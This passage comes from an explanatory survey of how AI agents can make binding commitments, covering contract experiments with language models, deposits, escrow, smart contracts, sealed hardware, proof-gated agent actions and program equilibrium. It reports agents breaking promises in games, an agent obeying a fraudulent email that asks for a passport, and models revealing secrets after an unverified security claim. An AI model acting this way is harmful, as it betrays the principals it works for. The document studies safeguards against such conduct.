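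On a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without any help and 0.80 with contracts, the best result of any arrangement in the study. Letting agents hand their decisions to a mediator raised the average to 0.70, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 0.59. When agents had a new partner each round and were shown that partner's past conduct, the average reached only 0.23 to 0.32.

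The gains were uneven. The non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, though its results varied widely between games, and Tewolde and colleagues call it "overly nice" in some. GPT-4o averaged 0.45. As in the theorem, a contract can raise the total while one party takes most of the increase.

Some proposals were also badly designed. In the public goods game, where several players decide whether to pay into a common pot, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. But in a trust game, where the two players have different roles, only 50% to 67% of proposals from each model other than Claude made cooperation stable.

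Even with contracts, it is still an equilibrium in this setting for every agent to refuse and then defect, because an agent that expects the others to refuse achieves nothing by accepting. The models rarely ended up in this equilibrium. The proof by Christoffersen and colleagues rules it out by assuming that an agent always accepts a contract that leaves it better off.

### Code against conversation

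The payments in these games depend on a few possible moves, which are easy to list. Wyse and colleagues set a harder drafting task in CT-Bench, a two-player board game. Each player crosses a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares and gives up a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. One starts with almost only red chips and the other with almost only blue, so they often need each other's chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. A player that does not reach it scores nothing.

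On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, neither can finish without two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, one player can finish alone and the other needs help. Each of six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, played against a copy of itself.

In the main version of the game, a player can promise to pay for a later move by its partner and then fail to do so. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates that ran from 1% for Haiku to 94% for a small Qwen model. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

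- **Tiles in code.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A separate language model turns the agreement into a short structured list, and both players must accept the list. A program then transfers the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of the chips it owes immediately scores zero.
- **Tiles in plain language.** The players negotiate over the same thing, but nobody summarises the result. At each turn, the separate model rereads the whole conversation and rules on whether the agreement covers the move.
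- **Points in code.** The players agree to hand over up to 20 of their points if they finish, and a program makes the transfer at the end.

When the contract specified the tiles in code, the players together earned 0.89 of the maximum possible reward, compared with 0.77 without a contract. On a board with a maximum of 140 points, that is a rise from about 108 to about 125.

The gain went mainly to the weaker player. On the 40 lopsided boards, the player that needed help earned 68% more with a contract than without one, while the earnings of the player that could finish alone did not change significantly. In 49% of these contracts, each side covered the same number of squares, even though one needed the deal much less. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player settled for an even split because it could not work out both a favourable contract and the new route it would open up.

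By contrast, 39% of the points contracts on the same boards gave points to only one player. A stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer gained a net 7.4 points on average. What a contract allows the parties to trade can therefore affect how they divide the gains, even when the models and boards stay the same.

The most surprising result was that, on boards where both players needed help, an enforced plain-language contract did worse than no contract. Both players finished in 46% of games with the plain-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a contract that specified the tiles in code.

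Plain-language and code contracts were about equally generous. Under both, the players together covered about 2.6 of the four squares they needed per game. They had to make up the difference by trading during play, but those with plain-language contracts proposed only 1.4 further trades per game, against 3.0 with code. When they turned down a trade, they said the contract made it unnecessary in 94% of cases, against 74% with code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that these agents "over-anchor" on the agreement, treating a partial deal as if it settled everything.

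This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of language. The players with code contracts saw a short list of squares and had to confirm it, which would have made missing squares easier to notice. The others had only a long conversation to check. A numbered list in plain English, accepted by both sides, might have worked as well as the code.

Other factors limit how widely the results apply. Most models played each board only once under each kind of contract. All six models are well behind the current frontier, and none was paired with a different model. The players could not renegotiate a contract after play began, and they could see the whole board from the start. Wyse and colleagues expect code to do less well when the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

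### What the terms leave out

A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why people almost never write one. Their main subject is the gap between what designers want from an AI system and what they tell it to do, but they draw on decades of research into ordinary contracts. In one example, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

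Several of the reasons they list apply to the database job:

- Neither agent may think of a customer who appears under two spellings.
- They may think of it but find it too costly to write a rule for every such case.
- The supplier may know how carefully it checked the records, but no court or program can verify this.
- The supplier may know that part of the file is damaged and keep quiet, because asking for a clause about it would reveal the problem.

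More capable agents should do better on the first two. The agents in ContractSim left out even an obvious clause about failed deliveries, which a stronger model might add. But capability alone will not make hidden effort verifiable, and it may make an agent better at deciding what to withhold. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also treats complete contracts as infeasible in practice for AI systems.

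When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what happens. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary of work by the economists Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore, control over an asset should go to the party whose decisions on matters the contract leaves open have the larger effect on joint profit. The supplier should therefore decide doubtful cases if the value of the database depends mostly on the supplier's judgement about which records to merge, and the buyer should decide them if it depends mostly on how the buyer prepares and uses the records.

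Precise terms can also do harm by encouraging agents to focus on whatever is measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair and so encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, a contract that paid for each duplicate record removed would encourage the supplier's agent to delete the records of different customers who share a name. It may be better to pay less for the measured part, or to pay a flat price. Contracts written in code are particularly prone to this problem because they can base payment only on what a program can check.

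Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, since breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The worker walks around it, because she knows that a court, an employer or her own conscience would treat breaking it as a breach.

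A program that releases payment for each box contains no such unwritten term. A person or language model who reads a plain-language contract can supply one, but the right term depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. So the parties can't be sure in advance how the reader will interpret the contract, and the reader may be wrong.

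Code suits terms the parties can list and measure, such as prices, dates and quantities. Terms about quality, good faith and unforeseen events are better written in plain language, provided the contract names who will interpret them. In the database contract, a program could release the 80 if the file arrives by Friday and a random sample of 500 records contains no more than five errors. A separate plain-language sentence could forbid the supplier from deleting genuine customers and name a reviewer to settle disputes.

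Both agents should read the code before they accept it. In CT-Bench, a language model translated a conversation into code very accurately, but a program would enforce a mistranslated price as reliably as a correct one.

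## Enforcement by deposit, escrow and checked actions

A term under which a defaulting supplier owes the buyer 90 is worth little if the supplier has no money or has already been deleted by its operator. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues assumes that payments happen automatically, so this problem doesn't arise. In practice, something has to hold the money or control the action before either side is tempted to default.

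Five devices can enforce commitments between agents. A deposit is money that a party hands over in advance and loses if it defaults. Escrow holds the payment until the work is done. A smart contract is a program that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A trusted execution environment isolates a computation from outsiders. The newest device is a gate that lets an agent act only after the agent proves that the action complies with the contract.

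| Device | What it prevents | What it must observe | Whom or what the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposit** | Defaults that gain less than the expected loss of the deposit | Whether a breach occurred | The holder of the deposit and the judge of the breach |
| **Escrow** | Taking the money without working, or the work without paying | Whether the work meets the terms | The holder and whoever settles disputes |
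| **Smart contract** | Interference with a payment once its conditions are met | Data on the blockchain, or reports of outside events | The code, the blockchain and the source of the reports |
| **Sealed computer** | Copying or keeping what the agents learned inside | Which program is running | The chip's maker, the machine's host and the program |
| **Checked actions** | Any action that could break the written terms | The state of everything the terms mention | The proof checker, the gate's software and the descriptions of the tools |

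A deposit only makes a breach expensive, whereas a gate on an agent's actions prevents it. This difference matters most for harm that money can't repair, such as a leaked passport.

### How large a deposit must be

Suppose the buyer pays the 80 in advance and the supplier's agent lodges a deposit D. If the supplier defaults, it loses the deposit with probability q. If it delivers, it still loses the deposit with probability f, because whoever judges the work sometimes makes a mistake. The supplier can therefore expect

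- 20 − fD if it delivers, and
- 80 − qD if it defaults.

Delivering is at least as good as defaulting when

D ≥ 60 / (q − f).

With q at 0.8 and f at 0.05, the deposit must be at least 80. Honest suppliers lose 4 of it on average, so the job is worth 16 to them instead of 20. The deposit grows quickly as detection gets worse:

| Chance of punishing a default (q) | Smallest deposit, with f at 0.05 | Average loss to an honest supplier |
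|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 240 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 20 |

In the last row, the average loss equals the supplier's whole gain from the job. If detection is any worse, no deposit will both deter cheats and attract honest suppliers. For this job, a supplier that defaults must be at least four times as likely to lose its deposit as one that works honestly.

The value of q also depends on the kind of breach. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing markets of AI agents, puts the chance of catching an agent that manipulates the timing of its work at about zero under one kind of check, 0.67 under a check that detects timeouts, and at least 0.90 under one that makes delays visible. With f still at 0.05, no deposit would deter this breach under the first check, while the second would require a deposit of about 97 and the third about 71.

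Money in a deposit also can't earn anything elsewhere. In the *Tempting the Agent* model, this cost can sometimes make a larger deposit increase the temptation to cheat. The model assumes that the cost never exceeds the fee for honest work. If it did, honest work would no longer pay, and the deposit could discourage it.

The parties must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If the buyer receives it, the deposit compensates them when the supplier defaults, but it also gives them a reason to complain about good work, which raises f.

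### Escrow and the disputes it leaves open

With escrow, the buyer hands the 80 to a third party or a program before work starts, and the supplier receives it on completion. As long as the holder can verify whether the supplier did the job, this stops the supplier from taking the money without doing the work and the buyer from keeping the work without paying.

Otherwise, the outcome depends on the rule for releasing the money. If the buyer must approve the payment, the hold-up problem returns, and the buyer's agent can demand 30 back from a supplier that has already spent its 60. If the supplier only has to report that the work is done, it can claim the 80 without working. If the money returns to the buyer after a deadline, the buyer gains by stalling.

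*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes judging a job only when the buyer disputes it. The supplier posts a stake before starting, and the system treats the work as successful unless the buyer objects within a fixed period and posts a matching bond. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Errors found after the period ends still lower the supplier's reputation score.

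Panels make mistakes, and bonds can compensate for them only up to a point. Suppose each side puts up a wager W, and the winner of the dispute takes the 80 and gets its own wager back plus the loser's. The panel picks the wrong side with probability γ. A supplier that did no work gains 80 + W if the panel errs and loses W if it doesn't, so it will concede only if

W > 80γ / (1 − 2γ).

The wager must exceed 10 if the panel errs in 10% of cases, 40 if it errs in 25%, and 160 if it errs in 40%. At 50%, honest and dishonest suppliers have the same prospects, so no wager can separate them. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) proves that no other choice of rewards and penalties avoids this limit. The parties should therefore measure an AI model's error rate on disputes like their own before they appoint it as arbiter.

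### Smart contracts and the world outside the blockchain

A smart contract can replace the human who holds money in escrow. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such a contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. In its example, one agent hires another to carry out a computation and deposits the payment in the contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished. The contract checks the proof and releases the payment, so neither agent has to trust the other.

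This works because a program can check the result of a computation by itself. It can't check whether two records in a customer database belong to the same person, or whether a parcel has arrived. Someone has to report such facts to it, and blockchain developers call a service that does this an oracle. The blockchain ensures that the program acts on the report, but not that the report is true. As Ciliberto and colleagues note, technical methods can establish where data came from and how it was processed, but its meaning still depends on the source.

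An oracle's error rates therefore determine q and f in the deposit formula. If it detects 80% of bad databases and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, the supplier's deposit must again be 80, even though the code enforcing it never fails. Faults in the code are a separate danger, as investors in The DAO, a fund run by smart contracts, found in 2016.

### How traders abuse commitment devices

Blockchain markets, where programs trade against one another for large sums, have already put commitment devices under pressure. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) uses this experience to question a common assumption in research on cooperation between AI agents, that whoever runs the device is neutral.

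On a blockchain, the operators who put transactions in order see them before they take effect. Suppose the buyer's agent needs 80 tokens to fund its escrow and sends a binding order to buy them at any price up to 1.05. An operator can buy the tokens first at 1.00 and resell them to the agent at 1.05, for a profit of 4. The operator can exploit the agent's commitment because it is credible. Similarly, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees every bid can raise the price by inserting a false bid just below the highest.

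Operators can also take bribes. Sun and colleagues give the example of two cars at a junction that follow random signals from a controller. If both obey, each can expect a payoff of 4.3. A car that bribes the controller to give it right of way gets 7, and the other driver can't prove the bribe, because an honest controller could have sent the same signal. An owner might also modify a car to misread the signal in its own favour, so that it still follows the rule but acts on false information.

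Agents can also attack the process others use to commit. Sun and colleagues expect agents to flood the network so that a mediator doesn't receive their rivals' commitments, and regard identity checks as a weak defence because one operator can easily pose as many agents.

A device can protect its integrity with cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, or its users can watch it and punish cheating. At the time, proving that a small neural network had run correctly took 10 to 20 times as long as running it, so most deployed systems relied on punishment. Punishment works badly when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the penalty. A deposit of 80 deters a supplier from defaulting to gain 60, but not to gain 6,000. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in April 2023 in which someone exploited such a mismatch, causing a loss of $20 million.

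The evidence comes from trading programs and extends to other AI agents only by analogy. Sun and colleagues call for experiments that test agents on working commitment devices.

### Payment systems for AI agents

Developers have since built payment systems for agents. One standard, x402, lets an agent request a resource, receive a price, authorise payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and get the resource in a single exchange. This suits purchases that arrive instantly. But *TessPay* (2026) criticises current systems for paying agents before they do the work, and proposes verifying the work before paying.

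*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents listed in a public blockchain registry, describes an alternative called the Agent Commerce Protocol. The client's money goes into an escrow program. If the job succeeds, the program deducts fees for the platform and an evaluator, then pays the rest to the supplier. If the job fails or expires, the program refunds the client. Every job settles through the same escrow program, so a flaw in it could affect all of them.

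Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Shopify, an online shopping company, released another escrow system in 2025. If a seller hasn't collected the money by a set time, the buyer can take it back without the seller's consent. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that the seller is often holding something for the buyer too, such as a hotel room. If the two holds expire at different times, the buyer's money may stay locked after the hotel has released the room, or the hotel may still be holding the room after the buyer has taken its money back.

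Some jobs also require the client to entrust the agent with money to spend. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) separates this money from the agent's fee. In its example, an agent must exchange $10 of a client's currency. The fee stays in escrow as usual, while the $10 is underwritten separately before release, and the agent must later submit evidence of the exchange. A supplier's deposit should likewise cover everything the supplier could steal, which may be much more than its fee.

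### Sealed computers that can forget

*Conditional Recall* explains that a trusted execution environment, besides keeping secrets, prevents outsiders, including the machine's operator, from tampering with the program. It can also produce an attestation, a certificate signed by the hardware that shows which program is running, so outsiders can check the program before sending it secrets. On recent Nvidia chips, this protection slows computation by at most 7%, so it is practical to run a language model inside.

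The exchange-or-delete scheme for selling ideas would also stop the buyer in the database job from copying the finished file and then refusing to pay. But the buyer can still decline the purchase, leaving the supplier with a cost of 60 and a file that nobody else wants. The supplier therefore still needs a deposit from the buyer or a binding rule for acceptance.

A seller could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts about a product without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with a buyer that wants a forklift. It receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, pays, and finds that it has bought an elephant. A buyer's agent inside the seal, by contrast, sees the whole product and knows what to ask about it. Even a narrow proof may reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible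 would have helped rival programmes.

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. If a buyer's agent bids too low, the seller's agent rejects the offer, and if it bids too high, a budget cap limits the loss. In one version of their model, ideas are worth between 0 and 1 and the seller should receive 60% of the value. The buyer starts to lose money on average once errors reach 0.4 without a cap, but can tolerate errors of up to 0.6 with one.

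Forgetting can also be a commitment in its own right. In an example from *Conditional Recall*, a customer visits a shop on two days and values the product at the same amount each day, somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the shopkeeper remembers the first visit, a purchase reveals that the customer is willing to pay more. The customer anticipates this and holds back:

1. The shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day, but only customers who value the product at 0.6 or more buy it.
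2. On the second day, the price doubles to 0.6 for those who bought and stays at 0.3 for the rest.
3. The shopkeeper earns 0.45 per customer on average.

A shopkeeper who visibly forgets can charge 0.5 on both days, and half the customers buy each time. This raises the shopkeeper's average earnings to 0.5 over the two days but lowers the customers' average gain from 0.325 to 0.25, so the two sides together end up slightly worse off. Forgetting can also help a bargainer refuse to compromise. In another example, a carpet buyer who keeps forgetting how long the haggling has lasted never gives in, and a seller who knows this accepts the low offer.

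All of this depends on the hardware being secure. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed environments by observing timing and patterns of memory access, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend further protection against anyone with physical access to the machine.

The agents must also recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered a buyer's question about a secret invention. Another model scored each answer from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything). The average score was 0.30 when the prompt said the agent was not in a sealed environment, and 0.45 when it merely said the agent was in one. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and a failed one lowered it to 0.09.

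All ten models became more guarded after a failed check, but they reacted very differently to a successful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, GPT-5.2's barely changed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 71% less than they had on the bare assertion. The attestations were simulated, and newer models may do better. Still, one unverified sentence increased disclosure by almost half, which a fraudster could exploit. It seems safer to have an ordinary program verify the attestation and start the agent only if it passes.

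### A proof with every action

A sealed computer protects what happens inside it, but most agents have to act outside it, such as by booking rooms or sending documents. Proof-Carrying Contracts, a framework by Ciliberto and colleagues, controls those actions. The agent works inside an "Airlock", an isolated environment whose only exits are the tools the contract allows. Each time the agent uses a tool, it must supply a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the action can't break the contract.

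Ciliberto and colleagues explain the system through a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract has the following terms:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
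- The agency earns 300 euros, held in escrow separately from the travel budget, once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa.
- If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Both parties then use attestation to check the Airlock's software, and the Airlock takes custody of the passport and the 300 euros.

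The work might then go as follows:

1. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock refuses the call.
2. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock records the first verdict.
3. It requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night for 900 euros. The proof is simple, since 900 is less than 2,000. It now has 1,100 euros for the other two nights, and the Airlock would refuse a booking for 1,200.
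4. An email that claims to come from the visa office asks for the passport. The agent obeys, but the address isn't the consulate's, so the Airlock refuses to send it.
5. The agent claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses. After all three bookings are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent claims again, and the 300 euros go to the agency without the family's approval.

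The Airlock does not need to detect the agency's bias or the fraudulent email. The Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove, and the requirement always has the same form: in every situation that fits what the agent can see and respects the terms, everything the action might cause must respect the terms too. The proof must also allow for changes while the Airlock is checking it, such as a new email or a later clock time.

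With ordinary escrow, either side can hold up the payment even after the goal is met. The last step prevents this. But the terms still determine who bears the risk of bad luck. The agency earns nothing if the consulate refuses the visa, even if the agency did everything right.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every moment from the start of the contract to its close, whatever the agent tries. They also prove that settlement can begin only if the goal has been met and that, if the contract has a deadline, either settlement or the closing procedure begins by then. A computer has checked their proofs. The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

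- The checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock's software runs as written.
- The Airlock starts the contract in a state that respects the terms and keeps it that way between the agent's actions.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything an action might do. A hotel that can add an undisclosed fee would break this assumption.
- The Airlock's records match the outside world.
- The written terms capture what the parties want. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but doesn't require their dates to match, permits a useless trip.
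- The agent can't affect anything the contract protects except through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's honesty or skill, so the parties can replace the agent without repeating the analysis. But the guarantees don't ensure that the agent will finish the job or that a bank will complete a transfer. A hotel could also write its description to raise the rating a model gives it. The theorems cover one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources, and chains of subcontracts, to a second paper.

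### What the proofs cost

People used to write machine-checked proofs by hand, which was too slow for everyday transactions. AI systems now write them for difficult mathematical results, and most proofs in the travel contract need only simple arithmetic or a check against a short list. Finding these proofs should therefore take little time or computing power. The agent can also pass the task to a specialised prover, because the Airlock will reject any incorrect proof. Harder proofs may still take too long, in which case the action doesn't run and the job may fail without a breach of the terms.

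The work of deciding what to prove is harder to reduce. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), warns that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. If the travel contract is formulated wrongly, the family can end up in the wrong city even though the proof is correct. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI could help here too, by searching for trips that satisfy the terms but that no family would want. They also propose reusable modules for common operations such as payments.

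They give no figures for the overhead of any of this. They write that an evaluation should measure how long proofs take to find, how many requests expire before a proof is found, and how much useful work gets done, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything. For a job worth 100, the parties would probably need a ready-made template.

### The signatures underneath

Most of these devices rely on digital signatures, which are mathematical codes that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. An agent signs to release money on a blockchain, and a sealed computer signs its attestation. Anyone who could forge these signatures could empty an escrow or pass off an ordinary computer as a sealed one.

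In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards approved by NIST, the US standards agency, to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Since they have not named the affected methods, outsiders can't yet tell whether a particular blockchain or attestation system is at risk.

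A signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers may have other faults. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened one such scheme, HAWK, although the attack affected no systems in use. Parties that lock up money for years should therefore choose a device that uses an approved standard and lets them replace the signature scheme later. A smart contract that nobody can alter may not allow that replacement.

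## Agents that commit by showing each other their code

Two agents that can read each other's code might be able to commit without a third party to hold a deposit or judge the work for escrow. Each can instead make its behavior depend on what the other's code will do.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would gain by replacing its own.

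### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Suppose both agents in the database job submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, perform your side of the deal. Otherwise, do nothing." The programs are identical, so the buyer pays, the supplier delivers, and each gains 20.

If the supplier submits anything else, the comparison fails and the buyer's program keeps the money. The supplier then gets 0 if it doesn't deliver and −60 if it does. A buyer that switches programs gets 0 if it keeps the money and −80 if it pays. Neither can improve on 20 by switching, even though this is a single deal with no court and no deposit. In the ordinary game, the supplier could default and still collect the 80, but here changing its program also changes what the buyer does.

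However, the program compares text rather than behaviour. In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space would break the match. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. Both agents would then do nothing and get 0. The principals could agree on an exact text in advance, but programs that two companies write independently will almost never match.

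Looser text checks can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

One repair is to have each program look for a mathematical proof about what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program, because a sound proof system proves only true statements, so if the supplier is going to default, the program can't find a proof that the supplier will deliver.

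When two such programs meet, both cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other, which depends on a proof about itself, and so on. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The argument uses a sentence, L, that refers to its own proof: "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
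2. Putting L together with the fact that L has a proof gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates once it finds such a proof, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 begin with "L has a proof" and end with "both programs cooperate". That is exactly what L claims, so together they prove L.
5. L therefore does have a proof. By step 2, there is also a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find it and cooperate.

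Extra spaces in the code make no difference, because the proof is about what the programs do. Oesterheld explains in the interview that the argument still works if the length of the proofs is limited, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs don't need the same limit.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous. The proof is the same five steps with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets the stricter one. Each program is the other with the two moves swapped, and swapping the moves throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit the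 strict program, it defects and the other cooperates.

The programs in these results are impractical to run as written because their search through possible proofs, though finite, would take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved what the outcomes would be, with a computer checking each step.

### Running the other program

A program could instead run its counterpart and copy what it does. If both programs try this, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without running its counterpart. Otherwise, the program simulates how its counterpart would play against it and copies that move.

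When two of these programs play each other, the chain of runs eventually reaches one that cooperates without running the other program. Each earlier run copies the move of the run after it, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

The stopping probability can't be too high, because a program that cooperates without looking will sometimes do so with a cheat. Suppose the buyer uses Oesterheld's program and the supplier delivers with probability p. The buyer pays with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the supplier can expect

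80 × [ε + (1 − ε)p] − 60p = 80ε + (20 − 80ε)p.

If ε is below 0.25, this rises with p, and the supplier does best by always delivering. The same calculation for a buyer facing a supplier that uses the program gives 100ε + (20 − 100ε)p, where p is now the chance that the buyer pays. The buyer does best by always paying if ε is below 0.2. An honest party gets 20 in either role, and the table shows what a cheating party gets by comparison.

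| Stopping probability (ε) | Supplier that never delivers | Buyer that never pays | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 30 | 3.3 runs |
| 0.2 | 16 | 20 | 5 runs |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 runs |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 1 | 100 runs |

A lower probability gives better protection but needs more computing. A hundred runs of a ten-line program take almost no computing, but for an agent that calls a large language model many times per run, they could easily cost more than the joint gain of 40.

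With three or more agents, the method needs another fix. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), points out that each run would then have to start at least two others. With three agents and ε at 0.1, each run leads to 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of runs grows without end. A shared random signal can solve this by making all the programs stop at the same level. Cooper and colleagues also generalise Oesterheld's program and prove that their version can sustain a much wider range of agreements than the original, even without a shared signal. Without the signal, however, simulation can't sustain every agreement that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

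The two principals can choose different repairs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that looks for proofs and one that runs its opponent also cooperate with each other, and that neither side gains by switching programs.

### Bad outcomes can be stable too

Economists call a result a "folk theorem" if it shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Tennenholtz proved one for programs, and *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a more general one for conditional commitments of any kind. For every two-player game, it constructs a set of commitment devices that can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other did its worst. Committing is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game.

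In the database job, each side can limit the other to 0 by not performing. The theorem therefore covers the fair deal, with 20 for each, but also much worse ones. Suppose the supplier's program delivers 85% of the time if the buyer's program always pays, and never delivers otherwise. The buyer expects 85 − 80 = 5 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, so it accepts. The supplier expects 80 − 51 = 29. The joint gain falls from 40 to 34, and the supplier gets most of it.

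Doing nothing is also an equilibrium. If the supplier's program never delivers, no matter what code it reads, the buyer can't do better than never paying. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the agents still need a way to agree on a particular deal. If each agent insists on a program that favours its own side, both may get 0.

Some equilibria are good for the agents and bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues give the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. The promise removes the reason to cut prices, so all the shops can end up charging what a monopolist would.

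They also show that conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other, with a definite result for every possible text.

Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They used eight simple programs and a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both sides cooperated 61% of the time. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. With a different set of programs, or a different assumption about an unsolved question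 on proof lengths, at least 95% of populations still did.

That is encouraging, but the researchers chose the programs. A population also has many generations to drop the ones that do badly, while two agents that meet once to trade a database have only one chance.

### Revealing a secret only to a committed partner

Agents that can bind themselves may still fail to reach a good deal because one of them knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country A proposes a split, and if country B refuses, they fight. Only B knows whether its army is strong or weak.

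Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. B has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, so it expects 60 from a war in the first case and 20 in the second. Offering B 60 would guarantee peace but leave A with only 40. Offering 20 leaves A with 80 if B is weak and leads to war if B is strong. A does better on average with the low offer as long as it thinks the chance that B is strong is below two-thirds. If A makes that offer and B is strong, they fight and lose a total of 20.

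B could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences that A could then attack by surprise, so B keeps them out. A buyer in the database job would face a similar problem if the only way to prove that its file was easy to clean was to show customer records that the supplier might copy.

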